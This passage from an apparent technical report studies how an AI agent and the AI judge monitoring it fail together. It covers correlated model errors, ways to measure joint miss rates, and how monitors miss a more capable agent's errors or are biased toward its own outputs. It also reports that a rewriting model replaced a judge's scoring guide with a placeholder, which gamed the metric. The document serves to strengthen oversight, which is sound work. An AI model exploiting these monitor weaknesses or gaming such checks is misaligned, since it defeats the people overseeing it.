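As in the last example, each method in the table fails half the time on its own hardest 10% of inputs and 1% of the time on the rest. Only the number of hard inputs the methods share changes.

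| Share of hard inputs in common | Both fail | B fails, given that A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 43% |
| Half | 1.3% | 22% |
| A tenth | 0.35% | 5.9% |
| None | 0.11% | 1.8% |

The third row matches independence exactly, because a tenth of the hard inputs would overlap by chance. Two methods that share only half their hard inputs still fail together nearly four times as often as independence predicts.

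This version of the model suits an agent and its judge better, since they do different jobs. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that the agent proposes a bad payment for invoice x, and θ_B(x) the probability that the judge would miss it. A sixty-line invoice in poor handwriting is probably hard for both. But an agent may easily miss a duplicate invoice that a judge with a list of past payments would catch at once. The covariance could therefore be positive or negative, depending on the invoices and on what the judge can see. For example, Yang measured nearly independent misses for a rule engine and a judge, which tend to fail on different cases.

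Both formulas assume that only difficulty connects the two failures. A shared cause, such as a bad policy file, adds further dependence. Removing coupling factors eliminates this added dependence but leaves the dependence that comes from the invoices themselves. The two are hard to separate in practice. When Yang tried to do so for pairs of judges, the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty and a miss were defined.

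### Programs written by language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

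That comparison understates the problem because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these 121 pairs came from different agent products. The most common mistake was again geometrical. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

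A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. If the failures had been independent, a majority vote among three programs would have averaged less than one failure per million.

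In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written from the same specification fail independently. They used 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt, and discarded any program that failed three basic tests. For each remaining pair, they compared the number of tests that both programs failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number is F₁ × F₂ ÷ T. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72% did.

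A single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. That gain is 0.44 of what independent failures would have given, which implies a success rate of roughly 95% under independence. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 0.24 of the gain that independent failures would have given.

Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Three programs written with the same style of prompt achieved 0.41 of the possible gain, and three written with a mixture of styles achieved 0.44. This is discouraging for a company that uses one model as both agent and judge and relies on different instructions to make them fail independently. The comparison is loose, however, because all three prompts were for the same program, whereas an agent and a judge are given different tasks.

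Mixing models helped more, but a mix did not always beat one good model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem about connected areas of a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. Two layers can therefore look different in a modest-sized test and still share a weakness.

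The researchers did not test the largest models, and their chance calculation treats all tests of one type as equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, some of the excess over chance must come from tests that are hard for any program, so the excess does not measure how alike the models are. This matters little to an operator who only wants to know how often both layers fail.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

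*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on benchmark questions that both get wrong. According to a summary in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, the study examined more than 350 models, and on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time. If two models chose at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time.

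Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. The last result calls for caution, according to the study, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may prefer them for that reason alone.

A judge that calculates the payment itself and compares it with the agent's proposal misses an error when both arrive at the same wrong figure. Suppose the judge would get half of the agent's wrong payments wrong too, and would match the agent's figure in 60% of those cases. It would then miss 30% of the agent's errors (0.5 × 0.6) and block the rest, including some where its own figure was also wrong. This calculation depends on how often the judge is wrong when the agent is, which a study restricted to questions that both models got wrong cannot measure.

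*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, uses a different measure, which subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will agree on at least 81% of them even if their errors are independent. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, as well as its final choice.

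Goel and colleagues used this measure to study language models that grade other models' answers. The graders tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for how good those models were. They also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and they argue that this undermines the use of AI to oversee AI.

The finding about capability seems to conflict with what Nogueira and colleagues saw in code, where the strongest models had the most distinctive failures, but the two studies measured different things. The capability study counts shared wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, where a tempting option can attract every good model. Nogueira and colleagues counted failed tests, and their weaker models often failed the same ones because of simple errors that the stronger models avoided. They also tested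 only twelve models. The evidence that capable models make similar errors is broader, but it doesn't justify assuming that every upgrade makes an agent's errors more like its judge's.

### From benchmark answers to bad payments

Given these studies, independent failure is a poor starting assumption for any two language models, including models from different companies. The studies are much less useful for estimating how often a judge will miss an agent's bad action, because the judge's position differs from that of a second model answering the same question.

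The judge sees what the agent has proposed, and a benchmark on which models answer separately does not measure how this affects the judge. Seeing the proposal helps where checking a payment is easier than preparing it. It can also hurt if the agent's explanation is persuasive, or if the judge favours proposals that resemble its own work, as the graders did.

Bad payments also have causes that exam questions do not test, such as text planted in a forged invoice. Two models can be alike on school mathematics and still differ in how easily such text deceives them. Even for ordinary mistakes, the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula depends on the mix of cases, because it is an average over the inputs the two layers receive. A benchmark figure therefore applies to the payments office only if invoices are hard for the agent and the judge in the same way as the benchmark's questions.

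Ghanem argues that AI systems built from the same material will fail together when they write, defend and test software. He presents this as a hypothesis because researchers have measured correlated failure in pairs of programs and in models that grade other models, but not yet across all three roles.

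## Measuring how often both layers miss

The research on separately built programs and models suggests that an agent and its judge will miss some of the same bad payments, but an operator can't determine how many from that research. The operator has to collect bad payments, run both layers on them and count the ones that both miss.

### Filling in a two-by-two table

The tester takes actions that people have labelled as bad and runs both layers on each one, even if one layer would already have stopped it. The tester then sorts the actions into four groups: those missed by both layers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Finally, the tester multiplies the two layers' miss rates and compares the product with the share of actions that both layers missed.

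Yang used this procedure to test the multiplication argument on 1,119 agent actions, such as deleting a production database or publishing a password. Of these, 560 were labeled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". The miss rates come from the "block" actions and the false-alarm rates from the "allow" actions. The layers were four judges and a rule engine with 174 patterns. Three of the judges were Anthropic models, and the fourth was recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives the counts for two pairs, reconstructed from the published figures.

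| 560 bad actions | Two judges (Haiku and Opus) | Rule engine and one judge (Opus) |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 29 | 7 |
| Only the first misses | 30 | 68 |
| Only the second misses | 30 | 52 |
| Neither misses | 471 | 433 |
| Joint misses expected if independent | 6.2 | 7.9 |

The last row is calculated from each layer's total misses, assuming the layers miss independently. For example, each judge missed 59 of the 560 actions, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about six of the same actions (59 × 59 ÷ 560).

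To measure how often both layers miss, an operator has to test them on the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, correct an earlier version of their work that did not do this. They study safeguards against people who try to talk a language model into harmful answers. In the earlier version, they tested each safeguard with prompts tailored to defeat it, which showed which harmful requests could get past each safeguard but not whether any one prompt would get past two. Similarly, an operator who tests the agent on January's invoices and the judge on February's learns how often each one misses, but not how often both miss on the same invoice.

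Running the assembled system end to end is also worthwhile. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their measurements of individual safeguards to predict that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

The labels on test cases need care too, because they can give away the answer or be wrong. Yang's test actions came with descriptions written by people, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of bad actions contained a word that gave the threat away, so Yang hid the descriptions from the judges. On one set, an additional judge from DeepSeek missed five bad actions without the descriptions and none with them. A file called "forged invoice 12" would likewise give away the answer in a test of the payments judge. Using a language model to label the cases can also introduce errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their automated grader identical prompts twice and got a different label 4.7% of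 the time, which is a lot of noise if the joint miss rate is around 1%.

When one of the layers is the agent, the tester starts from invoices that could lead to a bad payment, such as duplicates and forgeries. The agent misses if it proposes the bad payment. If it doesn't propose one, the judge has nothing to review, so the tester writes the bad payment the agent might have proposed and gives it to the judge.

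Suppose the agent proposes a bad payment on 40 of 400 such invoices. The judge lets through 16 of these 40 bad payments and 36 of the 360 that the tester wrote, so its overall miss rate is 52 out of 400, or 13%. If the agent and judge failed independently, the judge would miss about five of the agent's 40 bad payments instead of 16. Its miss rate on the agent's errors is 40%, so an operator who used 13% to calculate losses would understate them by about two-thirds.

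### Why the test needs the agent's own errors

Authored cases take little work to produce, and they can cover disasters that have not happened yet. But a judge may catch them more easily than an agent's real mistakes. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on a simulated customer-support desk, where a program inserted one fault into each of many correct runs. In 50 of these runs, the fault was stopping too early, and the judge flagged 44. Mohammadi then gave 60 requests to an agent built on the same model as the judge. Automatic checks found 13 failures, all early stops, and the judge flagged only six.

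The other seven ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had resolved the request, a kind of reply the program had never produced. Thirteen failures is a small sample, and the automatic checks could not detect two of the six fault types. Still, if a judge catches 88% of authored faults but only 46% of real ones of the same type, an operator who relied on the first figure would overestimate how many real faults it catches.

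The way a test presents an action to the judge can also make the judge look better than it is. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are more lenient towards an action when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier output. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed instructions an attacker had planted. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and weaker or absent when the action came from another model or a person. Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference. A judge that runs inside the agent's session therefore needs to be tested there, because a test on stored examples may miss the bias.

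Testing a judge on errors from last year's agent may underestimate how often it misses the current agent's errors. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave three fixed judges the code patches that 35 publicly released agents had written for 250 software problems. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches, even after Li accounted for differences between the problems. This may be because a better agent's failed patches are closer to correct, though Li did not establish this.

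Li also used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the judges' scores for a new version of an agent, based on their error rates on the old version. The average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of the increase is noise, which the formula magnifies, but the result is a good reason to measure the judges' error rates again every time the agent changes.

Real errors are hard to collect without bias, because bad payments that the judge blocked are easy to find, while those it missed went out among thousands of good ones. An operator who builds a test set only from blocked payments will measure a miss rate of about zero. People can avoid this bias by checking a random sample of the payments that the judge allowed. But when both layers work properly, only about 20 of the 9,781 payments sent each month are bad, so checking 500 of them would find one on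 average. Supplier complaints and returned transfers will reveal other errors, but only the kinds that somebody notices.

Most operators will therefore need authored cases for volume and the agent's own errors for realism. They should report results for each group separately, because in a combined figure a large authored set would outweigh a few real errors.

Each bad case should also have a matching correct case, such as the same invoice with the supplier's correct account. Mohammadi tested a judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. Another judge, based on a smaller model, caught 99% of all faults by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

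### Three measures of dependence

The correlation φ (phi) summarizes the whole two-by-two table. If a is the number of cases that both layers miss, b and c are the numbers that only one misses, and d is the number that neither misses, then

φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

It is 0 when the misses are independent, 1 when the two layers miss exactly the same cases, and negative when they overlap less than chance predicts. It also gives the joint miss rate directly. For miss rates p₁ and p₂,

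joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For the two judges in the table, φ is 0.43 and the joint rate is 0.011 + 0.43 × 0.094, or 5.2%. The median φ was 0.34 across Yang's six pairs of judges and 0.002 across the four pairs that combined a judge with the rule engine.

A low φ can be misleading when the layers have very different miss rates. Suppose the judge misses 10% of bad payments and a filter misses 50%, including every payment that the judge misses. The filter catches nothing that the judge misses, yet φ is only 0.33, the highest value those two miss rates allow. Yang therefore also reports each φ as a share of its maximum.

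The table also gives the beta factor, β. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and it is perhaps the most widely used way of calculating common-cause failures. The model assumes that failures without a shared cause coincide only by chance, so for two similar layers that each miss a share Q of bad actions,

joint miss rate = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

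With Q at 10.5% and a joint rate of 5.2%, β is 0.46. One judge shares 49% of the other's misses (29 of 59), and β is slightly lower because it excludes the overlap that the model attributes to coincidence.

For layers with different miss rates, Rausand and Lundteigen suggest using the geometric mean as Q if the rates are of the same order of magnitude. The model cannot represent layers that miss the same actions less often than expected by chance. The rule engine and the judge both missed 1.25% of actions, compared with the 1.41% expected by chance, so the closest fit the model allows is a β of zero.

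A β of 0.46, or 46%, is very high by engineering standards. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make safety decisions and between 1% and 10% for sensors. An older checklist gives 30% to a system with the worst rating on every factor. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure for nuclear plants, the share of failure events in a pair of components that involve both. This share is about 1% for one type of pump failure. The comparable share in Yang's data is 33%, because 29 of the 89 actions that got past at least one of the two judges got past both.

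The comparison is loose, because pumps mostly fail when something breaks, while a judge that is working perfectly can still miss an action that is hard to recognize. For the same reason, 0.46 should not go into the earlier calculation, in which shared causes became the larger problem above a β of about 0.22. That β was the fraction of degraded spells that affect both layers, whereas 0.46 is a fraction of misses on individual actions.

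Nuclear analysts base their estimates on failures that really happened, and these have become rare. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants in 1997–2001 and only 13 in 2017–2020, and they warn that the lack of data is making estimates harder. Operators of AI systems can partly avoid this problem because they can run a judge on thousands of bad payments in an afternoon, although the results will be only as realistic as the payments.

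Yang's own measure converts the joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers, n. It is the number of independent layers, each with the group's typical miss rate, that would let through the same share of bad actions:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates)

For the two judges, n is ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054), or 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rule engine and the judge, n is 2.06.

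The lowest possible n is not always 1. Two layers together can never miss more than the better one misses alone, so n has a floor:

floor of n = ln(lowest single miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates)

| Measure | Two judges | Rule engine and one judge |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| β | 0.46 | 0 |
| Equivalent layers, n | 1.32 | 2.06 |
| Floor of n | 1.00 | 1.06 |

When the miss rates are far apart, the floor can be close to 2, and then a high n means very little. n can also be high when one layer is nearly useless. For example, a judge that decides by coin toss misses half of all bad payments independently of the agent, so n is exactly 2. Operators should therefore read n together with the joint miss rate.

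Yang's n grows slowly as judges are added. All four of Yang's judges together had an n of 1.79 layers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result using a different measure, the effective number of votes, which is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges. Its nine judges had errors with an average φ of 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Effective votes are suited to a panel that decides by voting, while Yang's n is suited to a chain of layers in which any one can stop the action.

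### What an extra layer catches

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to how many bad actions it will catch that other layers miss. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang listed the bad actions that all three missed and counted how many another layer would catch. Across the four groups, the rule engine caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21, counting an action once for each group that missed it.

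Yang then gave the rule engine extra rules for cloud computing. Its miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%, but it still caught the same 31 actions. In the set of cases where the new rules made the most difference, they caught 17 more bad actions, all of which all four judges had already caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of bad actions when used alone, but it caught two that a group of judges had missed.

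In the payments office, this means keeping a list of the bad payments that the agent proposed and the judge failed to catch. An improvement to the judge is worth making if it catches some of the payments on that list. A better score on the full test set may come entirely from payments the agent would never have proposed.

### Verdicts that pass the decision to a person

Yang's layers could answer "review", which refers the action to a person. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 bad actions, and the other judges each did so for between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of bad actions if "review" counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss.

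Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice:

- GPT-5.5 went from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.
- Its φ with the other judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33.
- The number of bad actions that it added to the other three judges fell from 21 to 13.
- Its apparent advantage as a judge from a different vendor, measured by n, roughly halved.
- In one set of cases, combinations of the rule engine and a judge beat pairs of judges by a significant margin in all 12 comparisons instead of six.

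Yang had no human reviewers and reports every result both ways. Counting every referral as a catch assumes that reviewers stop every bad action the judge refers to them. An operator who has reviewers can measure how often they do. As the judge, GPT-5.5 let eight bad actions through and referred 47. If reviewers stopped half of those 47, they and the judge together would miss 5.6% of bad actions. If reviewers stopped only 13.6%, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's trial of command approvals, the combined miss rate would be 8.7%.

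### Checking which model gave the verdict

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges and sent the actions in 112 batches. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the batches instead. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the response field that names the model.

The substitution affected 79% of the bad actions in one set of cases and 32% in another, so comparing the two sets would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang had decided in advance to analyse only the batches from the version that answered most often. That would have left 279 of the 560 bad actions, so Yang used all the batches and also reported the two versions separately.

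If an operator's agent runs on Opus 4.8, the operator might choose Opus 5 as the judge so that the two models differ. A substitution like this could have replaced Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, leaving the agent's own model to judge its work. The operator could detect this by recording the model named in every response, which takes almost no effort, if the vendor reports the model correctly.

Yang also reran the three Anthropic judges with fixed versions. Some of their individual rates changed greatly, even where the recorded version was the same as in an earlier run. The Sonnet judge raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 good actions, up from six. But the pairs of judges still overlapped heavily, and the rule engine still overlapped little with any of them. The overlap between two layers may therefore be more stable than their individual miss rates, although this is one study with one set of cases.

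### Hard cases or a shared weakness

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for any judge to assess, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because the judges share a weakness. The cause matters because replacing one judge might remove a shared weakness but would do little for an action that is hard for any judge, such as a payment that nobody could assess from the invoice alone.

To separate the two explanations, Yang scored each action's difficulty by the share of layers outside the pair under study that missed it. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess joint misses, or 62% if "review" counts as a miss. When Yang added the rule engine to the score, these figures fell to 32% and 48%.

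It is impossible to tell from the data which figure is right, because every measure of difficulty depends on some set of layers. If all four judges miss a certain trick, the two used to measure difficulty will miss it too, and the action will count as difficult when the real cause is a shared weakness. Including the rule engine, by contrast, makes difficulty seem less important, because its misses reveal little about what judges find hard. Yang also tested one specific weakness, disguised or encoded commands, and found that these tended to get past two judges less often than the rest.

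Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack several times on a model without safeguards and compared which harmful requests succeeded in each run. The average correlation (φ) between runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher φ, so their apparent shared weaknesses could be explained by some requests being easier to get answered than others. Excluding one safeguard that blocked almost everything, 71% of the correlation between safeguards disappeared when they adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model.

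The uncertainty matters when the operator decides what to change. Testing a replacement judge on the known joint misses is safer than relying on an estimate of how far the difficulty of the cases explains them.

### How many cases are enough

Joint misses are rare, so a small test can easily find none. If both layers miss a share p of bad payments, the chance of seeing no joint miss in N cases is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

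upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3 ÷ N

If a test of 300 bad payments finds no joint misses, the joint miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. With 100 bad payments, the limit is 3%. Mohammadi gives 3.6% for 100 cases because he uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 bad payments with no joint misses. Only bad payments count towards these totals, so adding good ones does not help.

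Detecting strong dependence takes fewer cases. Suppose the operator wants to know whether two layers both miss 1.1% of bad payments, as independence would predict, or 5.2%, as the two judges did. With 100 bad payments, the operator should expect about one joint miss at the lower rate and five at the higher. An operator who concludes that the layers are dependent after three or more joint misses will be wrong about one time in ten either way. With 300 payments and a threshold of eight joint misses, the chance of error falls to about 2% or less.

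One of Yang's three sets had too few bad actions to show which judge paired better with the rule engine. It had 129, and the rule engine had no joint misses with any of the judges. The rule engine missed only about 6% of the bad actions, so even a judge that missed 10% of them would have been expected to share less than one miss with it.

Even with all 560 bad actions, Yang could not establish that the rule engine and the judges fail independently. Before the main judges were rerun, Yang set the standard that the odds of a judge missing an action should differ by less than a factor of two between actions the rule engine missed and actions it caught. For the rule engine and Opus, the estimated ratio was 0.86, but the 90% interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79. The pair did not meet the standard because the interval extended below 0.5. The other three pairs did not meet it either. The data are compatible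 with both independence and moderate dependence.

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Mohammadi inserted 50 false promises into replies to customers, but used only four different sentences. The judge caught one sentence all eight times it appeared and the other three only once in 42 appearances combined, so the test is closer to four observations than to 50. Likewise, a test made of 300 copies of one forged invoice with different amounts mostly measures how often that forgery is caught, rather than fraud in general. The operator should therefore also report how many distinct schemes the test contains.

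### Unfamiliar cases and determined attackers

Yang's encouraging result for the rule engine depends on the kind of action. All three sets of cases came from the project that built the rule engine. The engine missed about 6% of the bad actions in each of the first two sets, but its developers had tuned the rules on one and added rules after seeing failures on the other. The third set covered cloud systems and other areas that the standard rules were not designed for, and the engine missed 53% of the bad actions in that set.

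Yang also tested the layers on another team's collection of risky commands. Of the 558 commands that all the layers assessed, the rule engine missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale from complete overlap to independence, the pairs of rule engine and judge were a little less than halfway to independence, though they still overlapped less than the pairs of judges. A payments office that adds a rule engine should expect something similar when a new kind of invoice arrives, and should measure the joint miss rate again.

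Nobody adapted Yang's cases to get past the layers, but a thief can keep sending altered invoices until one gets paid. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their strongest safeguard let through 3% of harmful requests from one automated attacker and 19% from another that made far fewer attempts. A joint miss rate measured on a fixed set of cases therefore likely understates the rate for deliberate fraud. An operator who worries about fraud should also hire someone to attack the two layers together, and count how many bad payments get past both.

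## Choosing a judge that fails differently from the agent

Suppose the payments office is choosing between two judges, one from the same model family as the agent and one from a different family. On a test set of bad payments written by people, the same-family judge misses 8% and the other misses 15%. On bad payments that the office's own agent proposed, the same-family judge misses 35% and the other still misses 15%. If the agent proposes 10,000 payments a month and 2% are bad, the same-family judge lets through 70 of the 200 bad payments, and the other lets through 30.

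The figures are invented, but Mohammadi found a similarly wide gap between authored and real errors.

### A ratio for the pair

Ghanem proposes to measure independence with a ratio, ρ (rho), that compares the two miss rates:

ρ = judge's miss rate on the agent's own errors ÷ judge's miss rate on errors planted independently of the agent

The same-family judge has a ρ of 4.4 and the different judge has a ρ of 1, which indicates independence. A ρ below 1 would mean the judge is especially good at catching this agent's errors. ρ depends on both the agent and the judge, so the same judge can have a ρ of 1 with one agent and 4 with another. For this reason, Ghanem objects to inferring independence from an organisation chart. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, covers the checkers' technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers. Two companies could be independent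 in all three ways and still license the same model.

The operator can estimate ρ with the test set described earlier, which contains both written cases and the agent's own errors. Ghanem recommends a separate ρ for each class of error, since a judge's errors might be independent of the agent's on duplicate invoices but not on foreign currencies. The operator should measure ρ again whenever the agent or the judge gets a new model, vendor or round of fine-tuning. The test cases should be kept secret and replaced regularly, because an adversary who learned them could tune against them.

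A high ρ, like a joint miss, can come from a weakness the judge shares with the agent or from errors that are hard for any judge. Running an unrelated judge on the same cases helps distinguish the two. If its ρ is also about 4, changing the model family will probably not help much. A low ρ, like a high n, does not make a judge good, since a judge that misses half of all errors has a ρ of 1. The office should therefore choose a judge by its miss rate on the agent's own errors, and use ρ to decide how far to trust the authored test.

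The comparison needs fewer errors if both judges review the same ones. Suppose the agent has made 40 errors, of which the same-family judge misses 14 and the other judge misses 6, including 4 that both miss. The judges disagree on 12 errors, and the same-family judge is wrong on 10 of them. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

Ghanem hypothesizes that measured overlap in how the models were made predicts ρ better than vendor names do, but the paper contains no experiment.

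### Another model family

A judge from another model family has a different base model from the agent and usually a different vendor. If the agent's model misreads "1.250" on a German invoice as one and a quarter, there is a fair chance the judge's model will not. The drawbacks are a second contract, a second set of prompts to maintain and possibly a weaker judge.

A judge from a different vendor may be less independent of the agent than it seems. Ghanem lists six things that two systems can share: training data; model lineage; training procedure and vendor; the surrounding tools and prompts; the method of checking; and the standard that the check applies. By his account, changing the vendor addresses the shared training procedure and vendor, and part of the shared lineage. Vendors train on much of the same public text, and one vendor's model may have learned from the outputs of another's.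 He cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs in which nine models made broadly the same coding errors.

Keeping the agent's model as the judge and writing better instructions for it may help only up to a point. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of rewriting a judge's scoring guide to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. The gains levelled off, and the only reliable improvement came from constraining the order of the judge's output. The study covered one judge on one task, and most of the reference scores came from a model that engineers had calibrated, but the result agrees with what Nogueira and colleagues found when they varied the prompts for writing programs.

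### A rule engine that the judge cannot overrule

In the payments office, a rule engine could check that the account is in the supplier register and that no earlier payment has the same invoice number. It shares no training with the agent, which fits Yang's finding that a rule engine and a judge missed bad actions almost independently. Its weakness, as Ghanem puts it, is coverage. It catches only the kinds of error that the people who wrote it thought of. The rules also need maintenance and will hold up some legitimate payments, such as the first one to a supplier that has changed banks. The agent and the rule engine can also share a policy error, for example if the same person mistakenly typed €50,000 into both the agent's instructions and the rules.

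It matters whether the rule engine or the judge prevails when they disagree. Wahi ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the surrounding software filled in each missing rating as 3 out of 5. Because human ratings happened to average close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken instructions. In Wahi's later design, mechanical checks run first and the judge can never reverse a mechanical rejection. The design still uses the judge for questions that rules can't settle.

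The same order of authority makes sense for payments. Suppose the agent makes 200 bad payments a month, the rule engine misses 40% of them, the judge misses 15%, and their misses are independent. If either can block a payment, 12 bad payments go out each month (200 × 0.40 × 0.15). If the judge can overrule the rule engine, 30 go out (200 × 0.15), the same number as with no rule engine, because every payment the judge allows goes out. Operators will be tempted to let the judge overrule the rule engine because this removes many false alarms. Sending the disputed payments to a person costs more but keeps the rule engine's protection.

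### Different evidence

Accountants guard against unreliable invoices with a three-way match, in which a clerk pays an invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order and the goods receipt. The purchasing department writes the order before the invoice exists, and the warehouse writes the receipt when it counts the boxes. A supplier who delivers 80 chairs and bills for 100 has no control over the receipt.

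An AI judge can work in the same way, taking the proposed amount and account from the agent but getting the order, the receipt and the supplier's registered account from the company's own records. For most payments it doesn't need the invoice. If a bad scan makes the agent misread the amount, the judge detects a mismatch, even if both run on the same model. Separate evidence can therefore protect against correlated failure even when the agent and judge have much else in common. In tests on payment approval, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that counting independent sources of evidence worked better than counting votes.

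Connecting the judge to three systems takes work, and someone has to keep the connections working. If the warehouse enters 3% of its receipts late, 300 good payments a month will also have to wait. Many bills, such as a consultant's fee, have no receipt to match, and for these the judge needs other evidence, perhaps a manager's confirmation that the work was done.

Records can also be less separate than they look. In some offices, when an invoice arrives without a purchase order, staff create one by copying the invoice's figures, so the match compares the invoice with itself. For each record that the judge uses, the operator should find out who wrote it, when, and from what. Even if all three records are genuine, they show only that the payment agrees with the order, not that the company should have ordered the chairs. Ghanem argues that no automatic check can settle this kind of question,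 because every such check starts from a specification that somebody has to take responsibility for.

### Serving, versions and update days

SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a study of Norwegian oil and gas facilities, describes a fire during which some emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. The valves were separate, but one hydraulic unit powered them, and air had probably stayed in its lines after an overhaul. An agent and a judge from different vendors can also share a point of failure if the company reaches both through one reseller or cloud provider. Running them separately requires another contract, security review and set of credentials. Even then, both still depend on the company's own network and on the software that passes each payment from the agent to the judge.

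Pinning a version means requesting one exact version of a model instead of the vendor's latest. It stops a routine upgrade from changing the agent and the judge at the same time, and it has almost no drawbacks in the first months. The vendor will eventually retire the version, and before then the agent may become too capable for the judge to monitor well, as Li's agents did. Pinning also fixes only the model, so the vendor can still change the serving software, and a harness update can still change the default prompt.

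The easiest way to separate the two layers is to update them on different days. Suppose the office updates the agent a week before the judge. On the earlier figures, the unchanged judge would raise about 51 flags that week if the agent were sound and about 218 if it were degraded. If the office had updated both on the same night, the number of flags might not have changed. But delaying an update that fixes a security flaw leaves the flaw in place longer. During that week the office also runs a new agent with a judge that may never have seen its output, so someone should test that combination too. Staggering updates works only for changes that the office controls or knows about.

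### A person who checks a sample

A person who reviews a random sample of paid invoices shares neither the model nor the serving system with the agent. This review does little to stop bad payments, but it is a powerful test for joint failure. When the agent and judge are both sound, a random sample of 50 payments will contain a bad one only about 10% of the time. When both have degraded as in the earlier table, about 8% of payments are bad, and the sample will contain at least one 99% of the time. Even if the reviewer recognises only half of the bad payments, the chance of finding at least one is still 88%. Reviewing 50 payments a month at three minutes each takes two and a half hours.

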